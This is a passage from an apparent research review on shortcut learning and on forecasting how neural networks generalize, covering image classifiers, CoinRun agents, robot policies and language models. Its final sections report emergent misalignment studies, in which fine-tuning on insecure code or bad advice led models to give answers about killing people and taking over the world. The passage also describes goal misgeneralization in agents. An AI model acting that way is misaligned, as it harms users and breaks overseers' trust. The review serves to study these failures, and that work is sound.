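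Hermann and Lampinen found that cues can be readable even in untrained networks, so a readable cue is weak evidence of learning. Kirichenko and colleagues ran an additional comparison and concluded that their networks had learned more than what is readable without training.

So when the shortcut is perfect and the core cue is much harder, a network may never learn the core cue. The same thing happened in a smaller network on the XOR task studied by LaBonte and Muthukumar. Four hidden units are enough to compute XOR exactly, but a network with ten still relied on a shortcut that was right 90 per cent of the time.

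Retraining the last layer does much less to reduce texture bias. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ordinary ImageNet network on the repainted images that Geirhos and colleagues used, and its shape bias rose from 21.4 to 34.0 per cent. Training the whole network on those images gives 81.4 per cent, so retraining the last layer closed only about a fifth of the gap. It also reduced ImageNet accuracy from 76.0 to 65.1 per cent.

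Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group, but the retrained models remain susceptible to spurious cues.

### Where the shortcut enters the network

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how much each part of a network contributes to shortcut learning. They trained some layers on clean images, in which the shortcut carried no information, and the others on skewed images, in which it nearly always gave the right label. They trained all the layers at the same time, so each could adapt to its neighbours.

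The table shows the result for a ResNet-18 on the bird task. The two figures marked "about" follow from the percentages they report.

| Earlier layers trained on | Last layer trained on | Errors on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| clean images | clean images | 2.1% |
| clean images | skewed images | about 2.2% |
| skewed images | clean images | about 7.4% |
| skewed images | skewed images | 18.2% |

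Training the last layer on clean images removes two thirds of the extra errors, which agrees with Kirichenko's results. But training the earlier layers on clean images removes nearly all of them, even if the last layer has learned only from skewed images. The last layer relies on the background because the earlier layers make the background easy for it to use. The last layer is therefore not the only cause of the errors, although it may be the easiest part to fix.

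Tsoy and Konstantinov tested four architectures on three kinds of shortcut: backgrounds, a person's sex as a cue to hair colour, and faint digits stamped on small photographs. When the shortcut was most predictive, a clean last layer removed 67 to 88 per cent of the extra errors in the networks they had pretrained on ImageNet. The remaining errors came from a training failure in which earlier layers had lost part of the core cue.

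No single layer accounted for a shortcut. The networks picked up the stamped digits in fairly early layers and the person's sex mostly in late ones. Repairing one layer may therefore fix one shortcut but not another.

Sound classifiers show a similar spread. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests networks that learn new kinds of sound from one or five examples, with background noise as the shortcut. In a small convolutional network, changing the background lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 per cent even when the classifier used only the output of the first layer. In a deeper network given five examples, the drop was 5 to 8 per cent after the first block of layers and about 10 per cent at the end of the network.

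Within a layer, the two cues may have partly separate units. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that image networks only partially separate spurious cues from others, and that the degree of separation depends on the architecture. Training settings affect which units keep responding to the same cue. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) tracked the units of a ResNet-18 trained on coloured digits. With a high learning rate, meaning large training steps, nearly all the units that responded mainly to the digit after about ten steps still did so at the end of training, but many that responded mainly to colour no longer did. The researchers think that images with a misleading colour cause large corrections, which undo the network's reliance on colour.

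### More parameters, more data, more thinking

Larger models usually train on more data, so it is hard to tell whether size or data reduces a shortcut. In Burgert and colleagues' tests, the network trained on 400 million captioned images was the most like people, but better training also helped a ResNet-50 of unchanged size. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites one earlier study that found more accurate models relied less on backgrounds, and another that found the training data mattered more than the training method.

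Pretraining probably helps because the network learns the core cue before it is exposed to the shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the birds had less influence on a ResNet-18 without pretraining, but the birds had also been made 40 per cent smaller in that experiment.

*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) compared multimodal reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers about images, at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models can take a shortcut by judging the text without using the image. The largest model was the most accurate overall, but all three did badly on some shifted data. A training method designed to counter the shortcut raised average accuracy on shifted data by 6.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, 6.8 for the 4-billion and 10.4 for the 8-billion. The largest model gained the most, although better training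 would have done little for it if limited capacity had been the main problem.

Language models that reason in writing can also spend more computation on a question by reasoning for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) had such models predict students' grades from study hours and from details such as sleep and stress, which had little to do with the grades. Without worked examples, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 got worse as they reasoned for longer, while Qwen3-32B got better. Where accuracy fell, the predictions depended less on study hours and more on those other details. The same models were more accurate when they used less computation, so a shortage of computation can't explain these errors.

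### A memory limit that makes errors optimal

Guo and Li (2026) prove in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that, for one kind of task, limited capacity makes confident mistakes part of the best policy. The task involves facts that follow no pattern, such as phone numbers, scattered at random among a vastly larger number of plausible falsehoods. A model sees every fact but can keep only a limited number of bits about which statements are facts. It must later say how confident it is that a given statement is a fact.

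Their theorem says that the number of bits needed per fact depends on how different the model's confidence in facts is from its confidence in falsehoods. The exact measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of confidence. With the usual logarithmic loss, the best model gives every fact the same high confidence. It gives most falsehoods zero, but it gives a fraction q of them exactly the same confidence as the facts. If the model keeps b bits per fact, then

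q = 2^(−b).

With 10 bits per fact, the model accepts about one falsehood in 1,000, and with 2 bits it accepts one in four. No confidence threshold can remove these errors without also removing the facts.

Confident errors save memory, though it may seem better for the model to forget some facts or be unsure. For example, a program could store a short fingerprint for each fact, a few bits calculated from it, and check each new statement against one stored fingerprint. Every fact would pass, and so would any falsehood that happened to match. Storing the facts in full would take far more memory. In one of Guo and Li's experiments, the facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and an exact list would take about 58 bits per string.

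If the model only has to answer yes or no, forgetting does save memory. A model that accepts about one falsehood in 1,000 needs 10 bits of memory per fact if it accepts every fact, but only 4 if it rejects half of them. But as the number of possible falsehoods grows without limit, no fixed number of bits per fact is enough to reject them all unless the model also rejects every fact.

Small transformers trained on the random strings behaved roughly as predicted. They gave some falsehoods the same high confidence as facts, and the difference between the distributions of confidence for facts and falsehoods was about 12 per cent larger than the minimum for their error rates. When Guo and Li fine-tuned a language model with 2 billion parameters on random numbers or real book numbers, the difference was 14 to 22 per cent larger than the minimum.

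### Why this excuse rarely covers image shortcuts

The theorem assumes the facts have no pattern, so each new phone number needs its own bits, however many others the model has stored. But a network that has learned the shape of a cow needs no more capacity for a million photographs of cows than for a thousand. More capacity also reduces the theorem's errors, since doubling the bits per fact squares the error rate, turning one in 1,000 into one in a million, whereas Sagawa's wider networks made more mistakes in the worst group. Finally, the theorem's errors occur on the training distribution, where an image shortcut usually works.

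Even for random facts, the limit depends partly on training. Guo and Li's budget counts the information a model stores about the facts, which can be far less than its parameters could hold. Their small transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter, but the fine-tuned language model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, perhaps because this kind of fine-tuning allows only limited adjustments to the original network. The theorem shows which errors are best for a given amount of stored information, but not whether the model could have stored more. Guo and Li expect that training the model further on the facts or letting it look them up would help.

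For backgrounds and hair colour, the evidence mainly suggests that the network learned the core cue but gives it too little weight. Training better explains the failure to use the cars and trucks beneath a perfectly predictive digit, and most of the preference for texture. None of these image experiments showed that the architecture was too small for the core cue, and several showed that it was large enough. Limited capacity remains a reasonable explanation when a model has to store many unrelated facts, or when an image network still fails at the core cue after training on plenty of data without the shortcut.

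## Forecasting behaviour when the cues come apart

Measurements that help explain why a network learned a particular cue can also help forecast what it will do when the cues no longer agree. Such a forecast takes six steps:

1. List the candidate cues, including ones the designers didn't intend.
2. Estimate each cue's predictivity from the training data, and its availability by training the same kind of network on data in which only that cue is informative.
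3. Predict which cue will dominate. If several cues are equally predictive, expect the most available one. If a less available cue predicts better, compare the number of examples with the switching point.
4. Name the shift, meaning which links between the cues and the label will change.
5. Predict what the network will do on inputs where the cues disagree. "Accuracy will fall" is too vague, because the forecast should name the wrong answer.
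6. Test the network on such inputs, and count separately the answers that match each cue and those that match none.

### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known test case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network controls an agent and learns from rewards instead of labels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. A program can generate any number of levels, so researchers can test agents on new ones. But the coin was at the far right in those too, so the test could not show whether an agent had learned to look for it.

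Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills when the environment changes but acts as if it had a goal other than the one training rewarded.

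The first step of the procedure gives at least three candidate cues: the coin, the rightward direction and the wall at the end. They always went together in training, so they were equally predictive. Moving right is probably the most available cue, since the agent doesn't have to find anything on the screen and makes progress with every step. If only the coin is moved, the forecast is that the agent will run competently to the right and miss the coin.

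That is what happened, but this forecast came after the result was known. Nobody had measured availability separately, for example by training one agent with randomly placed coins and another with an invisible coin at the end, and comparing how fast they learned.

In a further test, the researchers made the end wall permeable to see whether the agent was heading for the wall or just moving in one direction. It ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to its estimates. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different shortcuts from the same levels, so a correct forecast for one would have been wrong for the other.

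A maze experiment gives better evidence that availability can be used to forecast behaviour. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line was in its way. Scimeca and colleagues, and Hermann and Lampinen, had found that image classifiers learn or read off colour more easily than shape. Someone who knew only those results could have forecast the agent's choice.

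Intermediate steps towards a reward can also be cues. In another maze, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was valuable. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

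### How many random coins are enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in a larger share of the training levels for each successive agent. Random placement in 2 per cent of the levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. This is an early result from one simple game and networks trained from scratch.

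An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it quite often, so the researchers calculated how often such an agent would pick up an invisible coin. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it slightly less often than this baseline. In a similar comparison in *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a standard agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of shifted levels, against about 55.5 per cent for a program that chose at random among three rightward moves. The difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

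If that 55.5 per cent also applied to Langosco's levels, an agent that always moved right would lose only about 0.02 × 0.445, or 0.9 per cent, of its coins when 2 per cent of the levels were random. So making the shortcut less reliable by under one percentage point had a large effect on behaviour. By contrast, the shortcut in Puli and colleagues' linear experiment was wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the model still relied on it and memorized about 100 exceptions. In CoinRun, 2 per cent of the levels means 2,000 exceptions, each with many different screens, which may be much harder to memorize. A forecast should take into account how often the shortcut works, how many exceptions there are, and how easily the learner can memorize them.

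The location of the exceptions also matters. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the resulting agent found coins anywhere in a level. But when Langosco and colleagues placed cheese within a region around the upper right corner of a maze, the agent kept using location as a cue until that region was quite large. A plausible reason is that going to the corner first loses little reward when the cheese is always nearby. Designers who want to break a shortcut should therefore add cases in which following it loses a lot of reward.

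### Robots that follow the camera angle

*When Listening Becomes Easier*, an October 2026 study of robot-control models, shows how much the forecast depends on the learner. Each model has a backbone, which is a network already trained on images and text, and most also have a separate part that produces movements. In a simulator, the researchers trained the models on two tasks with different bowl locations, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles to put the cues in conflict. They counted a shortcut when the robot's gripper was nearer to the wrong bowl the first time it closed.

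The table shows averages over three training runs with the largest difference in camera angle.

| Model | Shortcut, crossed cues | Success, crossed cues | Success, cues as in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 62% |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone | 45% | 4% | 37% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 70% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 66% |

Camera angle and instruction identified the task equally well in training, so the differences in behaviour must come from the models themselves. SmolVLA and π0 both nearly always failed when the two cues conflicted, but π0 carried out the wrong task, while SmolVLA went for the right bowl and usually couldn't finish. A forecast that both would fail under the shift would have been correct, but it would not have described how their failures differed.

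Neither the size of the backbone nor its scores on general benchmarks predicted which models would take the shortcut. Shortcut use also depended on the cue. On a real robot, the version of SmolVLA with the older backbone followed the colour of a cup in 17.5 per cent of crossed trials, but it took the shortcut every time when a towel in the background also marked the task. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on cues that fill more of the image, although the towel added a second cue. Each condition had only one trained model.

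The researchers found a way to estimate the shortcut rate without running the robot. They take the first image of a training recording, pair it with the other task's instruction, and record the model's internal state h just before it produces a movement. They compare this state with two averages from ordinary training pairs, one with the same instruction (c_task) and one with the same camera angle (c_cue):

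action margin = ( ‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖ ) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

A positive margin means the state is closer to the one for the camera angle. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the shortcut rate. The method requires a trained model and a known pair of cues, so it can replace the robot trials in step 6 but not the list in step 1.

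The robot researchers used a method called task scrubbing to make their shortcut less available, whereas random coins make a shortcut less predictive. During training, an extra classifier is trained to identify the task from the model's visual features, while the features are adjusted to make this harder. The camera angle still predicts the task perfectly, but it is harder for the model to use. For π0, the shortcut rate fell from 99 per cent to 0 and success under crossed cues rose from 0 to 48 per cent. For π0.5, one of the three training runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90 per cent. The researchers used crossed tests to choose the strength of the scrubbing, so they had to know the shift beforehand.

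### When the forecast is a distribution

The three runs of π0.5 used the same data and architecture but did not all learn the same rule. D'Amour and colleagues point out that if the data reward a shortcut over the core cue, as with the surgeon's ink, networks trained in the same way should all fail in much the same way. Differences between the runs are therefore a sign of underspecification.

Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two parameters: the rate β at which an infected person infects others, and the number of days D an infection lasts. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the data determine only this difference. If it is 0.2 per day, a β of 0.3 with infections lasting 10 days fits the early cases as well as a β of 0.7 with infections lasting 2 days. But in the standard equations, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with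 the first pair of values, and under 5 per cent with the second. A fitting program returns one pair or the other depending on where its search starts.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in real genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together so often that any one of them can stand in for the rest. Using records from a mostly British group, they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each with a different choice of stand-ins. The predictors did about equally well on other people from that group but varied much more on people of non-British background. The rank correlation between the predictors' scores on the two groups was only 0.135, so choosing the predictor that scored best on the first group would have been little better than choosing at random for the second.

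For an underspecified task, a forecast should therefore give a probability for each rule, such as "about two in three training runs will produce a model that follows the instruction". Researchers can estimate these probabilities by repeating the training with different seeds and testing each model on inputs where the cues disagree. D'Amour and colleagues warn that changing the seed explores only some of the equally good rules, so the true spread may be larger. The spread is narrower when one cue is much more available than the others, as in Scimeca and colleagues' experiment.

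### Can the training data identify the right rule?

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, argue that no test on the training distribution can reliably pick out the rule that will hold outside it. They consider two possible processes that could have produced the data. The processes differ by at most ε on average within the training range, and each of the n measurements has random noise of size σ. Any method for deciding between them, including cross-validation, has a success rate for each process, and the lower of the two is at most

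Φ( √n · ε / (2σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and 100 measurements, the limit is 69 per cent. If the processes agree exactly within the range, it is 50 per cent however many measurements there are. This is the situation in CoinRun, where "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same rewards in every training level.

The claim depends on noise and sample size. With 10,000 measurements, the limit in the numerical example rises to almost 100 per cent, so more data from the same range can rule out a particular rival. But for any fixed amount of noisy data, other rivals will be too close to rule out.

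A few measurements just outside the range can be more useful than many inside it. If the two processes differ by 0.2 there, then by Aguilar and colleagues' second result, four measurements are enough to choose correctly between them about 98 per cent of the time. Similarly, a small share of levels with randomly placed coins is useful because the two goals lead to different rewards in those levels.

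Aguilar and colleagues also trained a network on the function sin(x) for x between −π and π. Beyond that range, its average error was 155.9 per cent of the function's average size. An identical network given sin x and cos x instead of x had an error of 0.3 per cent. Both networks did equally well within the range. The data had no noise, so in principle they were enough to identify the function, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge. The first network's failure was therefore due to its inductive bias, not the limit in the theorem.

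A neural network given the right inputs can still predict poorly outside its training range. In another example, the target was x², which becomes a straight line when both input and output are converted to logarithms. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2 per cent outside the training range, but a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3 per cent.

The theorem limits what anyone can learn from the data about the true rule. But a forecaster often wants to know which rule a network has learned. That is easier to find out, because the forecaster can run the network on any input, including ones that never occurred in training. Langosco and colleagues did not need to know the game's true reward to find out that their agent would run through a wall.

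### When a rule carries over

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a more encouraging result for rules that use only a few cues. Suppose each input has N separate features, and both the true rule and the learned one depend on at most k of them. If the number of training examples is at least roughly

(d + k log N) / ε,

where d measures how flexible rules on k features can be, then with high probability every such rule that fits all the examples has an error of at most ε. This holds on the training distribution and also on any other distribution in which the features used by the true rule or the learned rule keep their joint distribution. All other features can change arbitrarily. Because N appears only inside a logarithm, searching among a million features instead of a thousand merely doubles that term.

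The condition has to apply to the learned rule as well as the true one. If the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of cats and dogs, a network could learn to label the animals correctly when that pixel is red and swap the labels when it is yellow. It would make no mistakes in training but mislabel every photograph in which that pixel is yellow, even though cats and dogs look the same as before.

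Keeping each feature's own distribution unchanged is also not enough for the theorem's guarantee to hold. In the crossed robot tests, both camera angles and both instructions were as common as in training, but the researchers changed which angle appeared with which instruction. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee for a robot that uses the camera angle.

The proof assumes that the true rule is sparse and that the learner considers only sparse rules, a restriction ordinary networks don't have. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for cases where no rule fits perfectly. Sparsity also depends on what counts as a feature. The "green" rule for emeralds needs one feature and "grue" needs two, because it also depends on the date, but "grue" would need only one if it were itself a basic feature. Aaronson and colleagues partly address this by extending the theorem to rules that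 depend on a few combinations of features. Sparsity still can't choose between rules that each depend on one cue, such as "go to the coin" and "go right" in CoinRun.

The theorem makes it easier to specify which distribution shift matters for a forecast. Once researchers have measured which cues a network uses, they only need to ask whether the joint distribution of those cues and the core cue will stay the same.

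### Why a different dataset may not be a test

Many researchers test generalization by running a model on another dataset for the same task. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) checks whether this reveals shortcuts in question-answering models. These models receive a question and a passage and have to mark the words in the passage that answer the question. One known shortcut is to choose words in the passage that are close to words from the question.

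For each of five shortcuts, the researchers divided the test questions of SQuAD, the dataset the models were trained on, into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut by the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. They then ranked the models by reliance and compared this ranking with the rankings by ordinary accuracy on each dataset. They also trained a model on each dataset and measured its reliance on the same shortcuts.

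| Dataset | Agreement with the ranking by reliance | Drop in accuracy after training on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD itself | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

A ranking based on NaturalQuestions was almost unrelated to reliance on shortcuts, and one based on SearchQA was not much better. Both predicted reliance less well than the ordinary i.i.d. test. The comparison somewhat favours SQuAD, because the researchers also used SQuAD's questions to measure reliance.

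One explanation is that the same shortcuts work in several datasets, so a model can use them to do well on all of those datasets. This can't be the whole explanation, because training on TriviaQA led to strong reliance on shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was the best test. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual formats of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions affect the scores more than the shortcuts do. The study covers only a modest number of models and five known shortcuts, so the exact order of the datasets may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that researchers who choose a new test set without checking whether the cues disagree in it may learn nothing about the shortcut.

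### Signs of the rule inside the network

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to forecast a network's rule without running the network on any new inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. A network could get every training example right by checking either that there were as many opening as closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested. The two rules disagree on the string "))((", which has equal numbers of each bracket but is not properly nested.

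All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on the training distribution. On strings where the two rules gave different answers, 66 networks always followed the counting rule and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 per cent of the time. Many of the others were in between. In some cases, changing only the random seed changed the rate at which a network followed the nesting rule by more than 90 percentage points.

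The researchers then looked at how much attention each position in the string received. In some networks, part of the attention mechanism distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from other positions, even on ordinary training strings. Among networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with this pattern mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. Only 68 per cent of the networks that followed the rule had the pattern, so its absence was weaker evidence that a network would not follow the rule.

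The number of layers and the training settings predicted the rule even better, as long as the researchers had already seen other networks with the same settings. For new settings, this method was barely better than chance, ranking a nesting network above another network 54 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the attention pattern.

A feature can predict that a network will follow a rule without being part of how the network follows it. When the researchers removed the attention patterns, some networks followed the nesting rule less, but others followed it more. One common version of the pattern predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule, even though the pattern made the network less likely to do so. The method also worked for 79 language models that turned statements into questions, although its forecasts were less precise. Both tasks are artificial, and the researchers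 knew the competing rules before they looked for signs of them.

Eighteen single-layer networks followed neither rule on the new strings. They accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. This rule would have been right for only about three quarters of the training examples, and the networks did not use it on the training distribution, where they were almost always right. Li and colleagues think it was left over from early training. A forecaster who listed only the rules that fit the training data would have missed it, so the list in step 1 should also include cruder rules that a network may learn earlier in training.

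### Which failure and which shift

People who simply expect networks to fail under distribution shift will often be right, but that expectation does little to help them prevent the failure. From the predictivity and availability of the cues, we can forecast specifically that the CoinRun agent will run past the coin and that the maze agent will choose the yellow gem. These two properties also suggest which data to add. For CoinRun, that means levels where running to the end misses the coin, since adding levels with new obstacles would not help if the coin stayed in its usual place. For the robots, it means recordings of each task from both camera angles.

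We can make some of these forecasts without the rational view. It adds most to a purely mechanical account when the cues differ in predictivity, because it gives the switching point. Marty and colleagues tested such forecasts for coloured digits, but nobody has yet tested them for game agents or robots.

Neither account lets the designers forecast which shift will occur, because the original CoinRun levels contain no information about whether someone will later move the coin, remove the wall or put the start on the right. The designers can use the procedure to forecast behaviour separately for each of these changes, but they still have to judge how likely each change is and compare that with the break-even chance.

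## Forecasting how language models generalize from their training

The forecasting procedure starts with a list of candidate cues. The list had three cues for the CoinRun agent and two for the robots. A language model learns from so much text that nobody could list them all. Researchers have still made good forecasts when they could name one cue that training rewards and find a task on which it misleads. They have done much worse at forecasting what a model learns from further training on a small set of example answers.

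### Shared words and likely sentences

An early successful forecast concerned sentence inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, a second sentence that uses only words from the first usually does follow from it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen reasoned in 2019 that a network might therefore learn to rely on shared words and largely ignore grammar. Given "the lawyer thanked the judge", it would then label "the judge thanked the lawyer" as following. They wrote sentence pairs for which relying on shared words gives the wrong answer, and networks that did well on ordinary test data mostly gave that wrong answer.

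Word overlap is a cue for one task. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, looked for a cue that would affect almost any task. They followed Anderson's rational analysis and asked what problem a language model has to solve. For most of its training, the problem is to predict the next word of text from the internet. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to

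P(input | output) · P(output).

In a simple cipher, only one message fits the coded text, so fit alone would determine the answer if a network could estimate it perfectly. Its estimate is never perfect, and when several messages keep some probability, the network's choice shifts towards those more common in ordinary writing. Suppose the network estimates that the coded letters favour the right message over a wrong one by 9 to 1, but the wrong message is 20 times as common in ordinary writing. The combined odds are then 20 to 9 in favour of the wrong message.

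McCoy and colleagues therefore expected language models to make more errors when the right answer is unlikely text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. They also expected more errors on rare tasks than on equally difficult common ones. They expected the likelihood of the input to have a weaker effect than the likelihood of the answer.

Their main example was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers in online forums, and it is about 60 times as common on the internet as a shift of 2. The researchers took ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words to make the sentences even less likely. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 per cent of the messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13 per cent when it was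 an unlikely one. It also did much better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 2. When the correct decoding of a message with a shift of 12 was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", its output was "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Other tasks showed the same effect. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97 per cent of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent when it wasn't. How likely the input was mattered less, as expected. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in the cipher, its accuracy was 21 per cent for likely sentences and 11 per cent for unlikely ones.

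A language model can use the likelihood of an answer as a cue, just as an image classifier can use grass as a cue for a cow. Most sentences in the training text are ordinary, so a network that is uncertain how to decode a message does well on that text by favoring an ordinary sentence. The training distribution doesn't justify the uncertainty itself, because shifting letters back by 13 places is the same operation for every message.

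The forecast was also modest. The researchers predicted which of two cases would be harder, but not how much harder, and they chose tasks on which they expected GPT-4 to make mistakes.

### What training for reasoning changed

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its percentages are now out of date. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), using o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely. It also wrote more reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

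The gap between common and rare tasks shrank much more. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 per cent. The researchers suspected that these tasks had become too easy to show a difference, so they made some harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter i, the model was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

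This second study is a weaker test of the method. McCoy and colleagues gave reasons beforehand why training for reasoning might or might not remove the effects, so either result would have fit their account. o1-preview is also two years old. The direction of the effect may well hold for newer models whose training still begins with next-word prediction, but the 2024 figures are a poor basis for estimating its size.

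### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, including answers about killing people and taking over the world. A copy fine-tuned on secure code did not do this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, and others later produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice.

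If every training example gives bad advice on a medical question, the rules "give bad medical advice" and "give bad advice" fit the data equally well. The task is underspecified, as CoinRun was, so something other than the loss must explain why some models learn the broader rule.

Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda proposed an explanation in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), they found that the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, as measured by efficiency and stability. In terms of cues, their explanation concerns availability.

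Zhang and colleagues tried to get training to end at a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on risky financial advice, and varied how the step size changed during training. They looked for a run that fitted the training data better than another run but gave less harmful answers elsewhere. With at least 200 test questions, the largest advantage they found was about 4 points on a 100-point scale. This is consistent with the claim that the general solution is easier to reach, but they tested only one model, one dataset and one kind of change to the training.

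### A side effect that comes late

Other evidence fits the claim less well. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code with two random seeds, and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two were clearly more misaligned than their secure-code copies with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others were more misaligned with one seed but not the other.

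The researchers also tested copies saved at different points in training. On average, the affected models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by the last checkpoint before a significant difference in alignment appeared. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, reached that checkpoint after 8 of 40 steps. Wurgaft and colleagues' in-context experiments showed the reverse order, with the general predictor coming first. If the general solution were the most efficient way to lower the loss, one might expect it to appear while the loss is falling fastest, and in most models.

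The delay may partly come from the scale of measurement. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one field. They measured how often each model gave such advice in that field (p_in) and in another field (p_out). Across models and training settings, the two rates followed roughly the same line after a transformation:

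Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and α and β depend on the pair of fields.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is −3 and β is 1. When the model gives bad advice in 50 per cent of its answers in the training field, it gives bad advice in about 0.1 per cent of its answers in the other field. When the rate in the training field is 90 per cent, the rate in the other is about 4 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is about 25 per cent. The two rates rise together, but an experimenter would see almost no bad advice in the other field until the rate in the training field was close to 100 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein's test for a significant difference could easily miss the early part of such a rise.

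The two papers still lead to different advice. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping early, because a model can then keep most of what it learned about the task without becoming misaligned. Mukherjee and colleagues found that shorter training mostly moved models back along the same line, so the models gave less bad advice elsewhere mainly because they had learned less in the training field. Early stopping would be worthwhile for a line like the invented one, but not for one with a higher α. Sycophancy spread so readily that it was nearly as common elsewhere as in the training field. For unsafe advice, Mukherjee and colleagues got a better trade-off by changing only a model's last three layers, which made the line less steep.

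### Forecast or explanation?

So far, the claim that models learn the easier solution has only explained results after the fact, because researchers measured ease only after emergent misalignment had surprised them. Before anyone runs ordinary fine-tuning on a new dataset, researchers could measure separately how easily a model learns the narrow rule and the general one, then record a forecast of which it will learn.

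The most useful cases would be those in which misalignment doesn't spread. Someone who had expected all of Schreiber and Goldstein's models to learn the general solution would have been wrong about most of them. The claim that models learn the easier solution could still be right if the narrow solution is easier in smaller models, but that would need separate evidence, or the explanation would be circular.

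Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, come closer to a forecast, though of something else. They asked which questions would get bad answers from a fine-tuned model. Their method has four steps:

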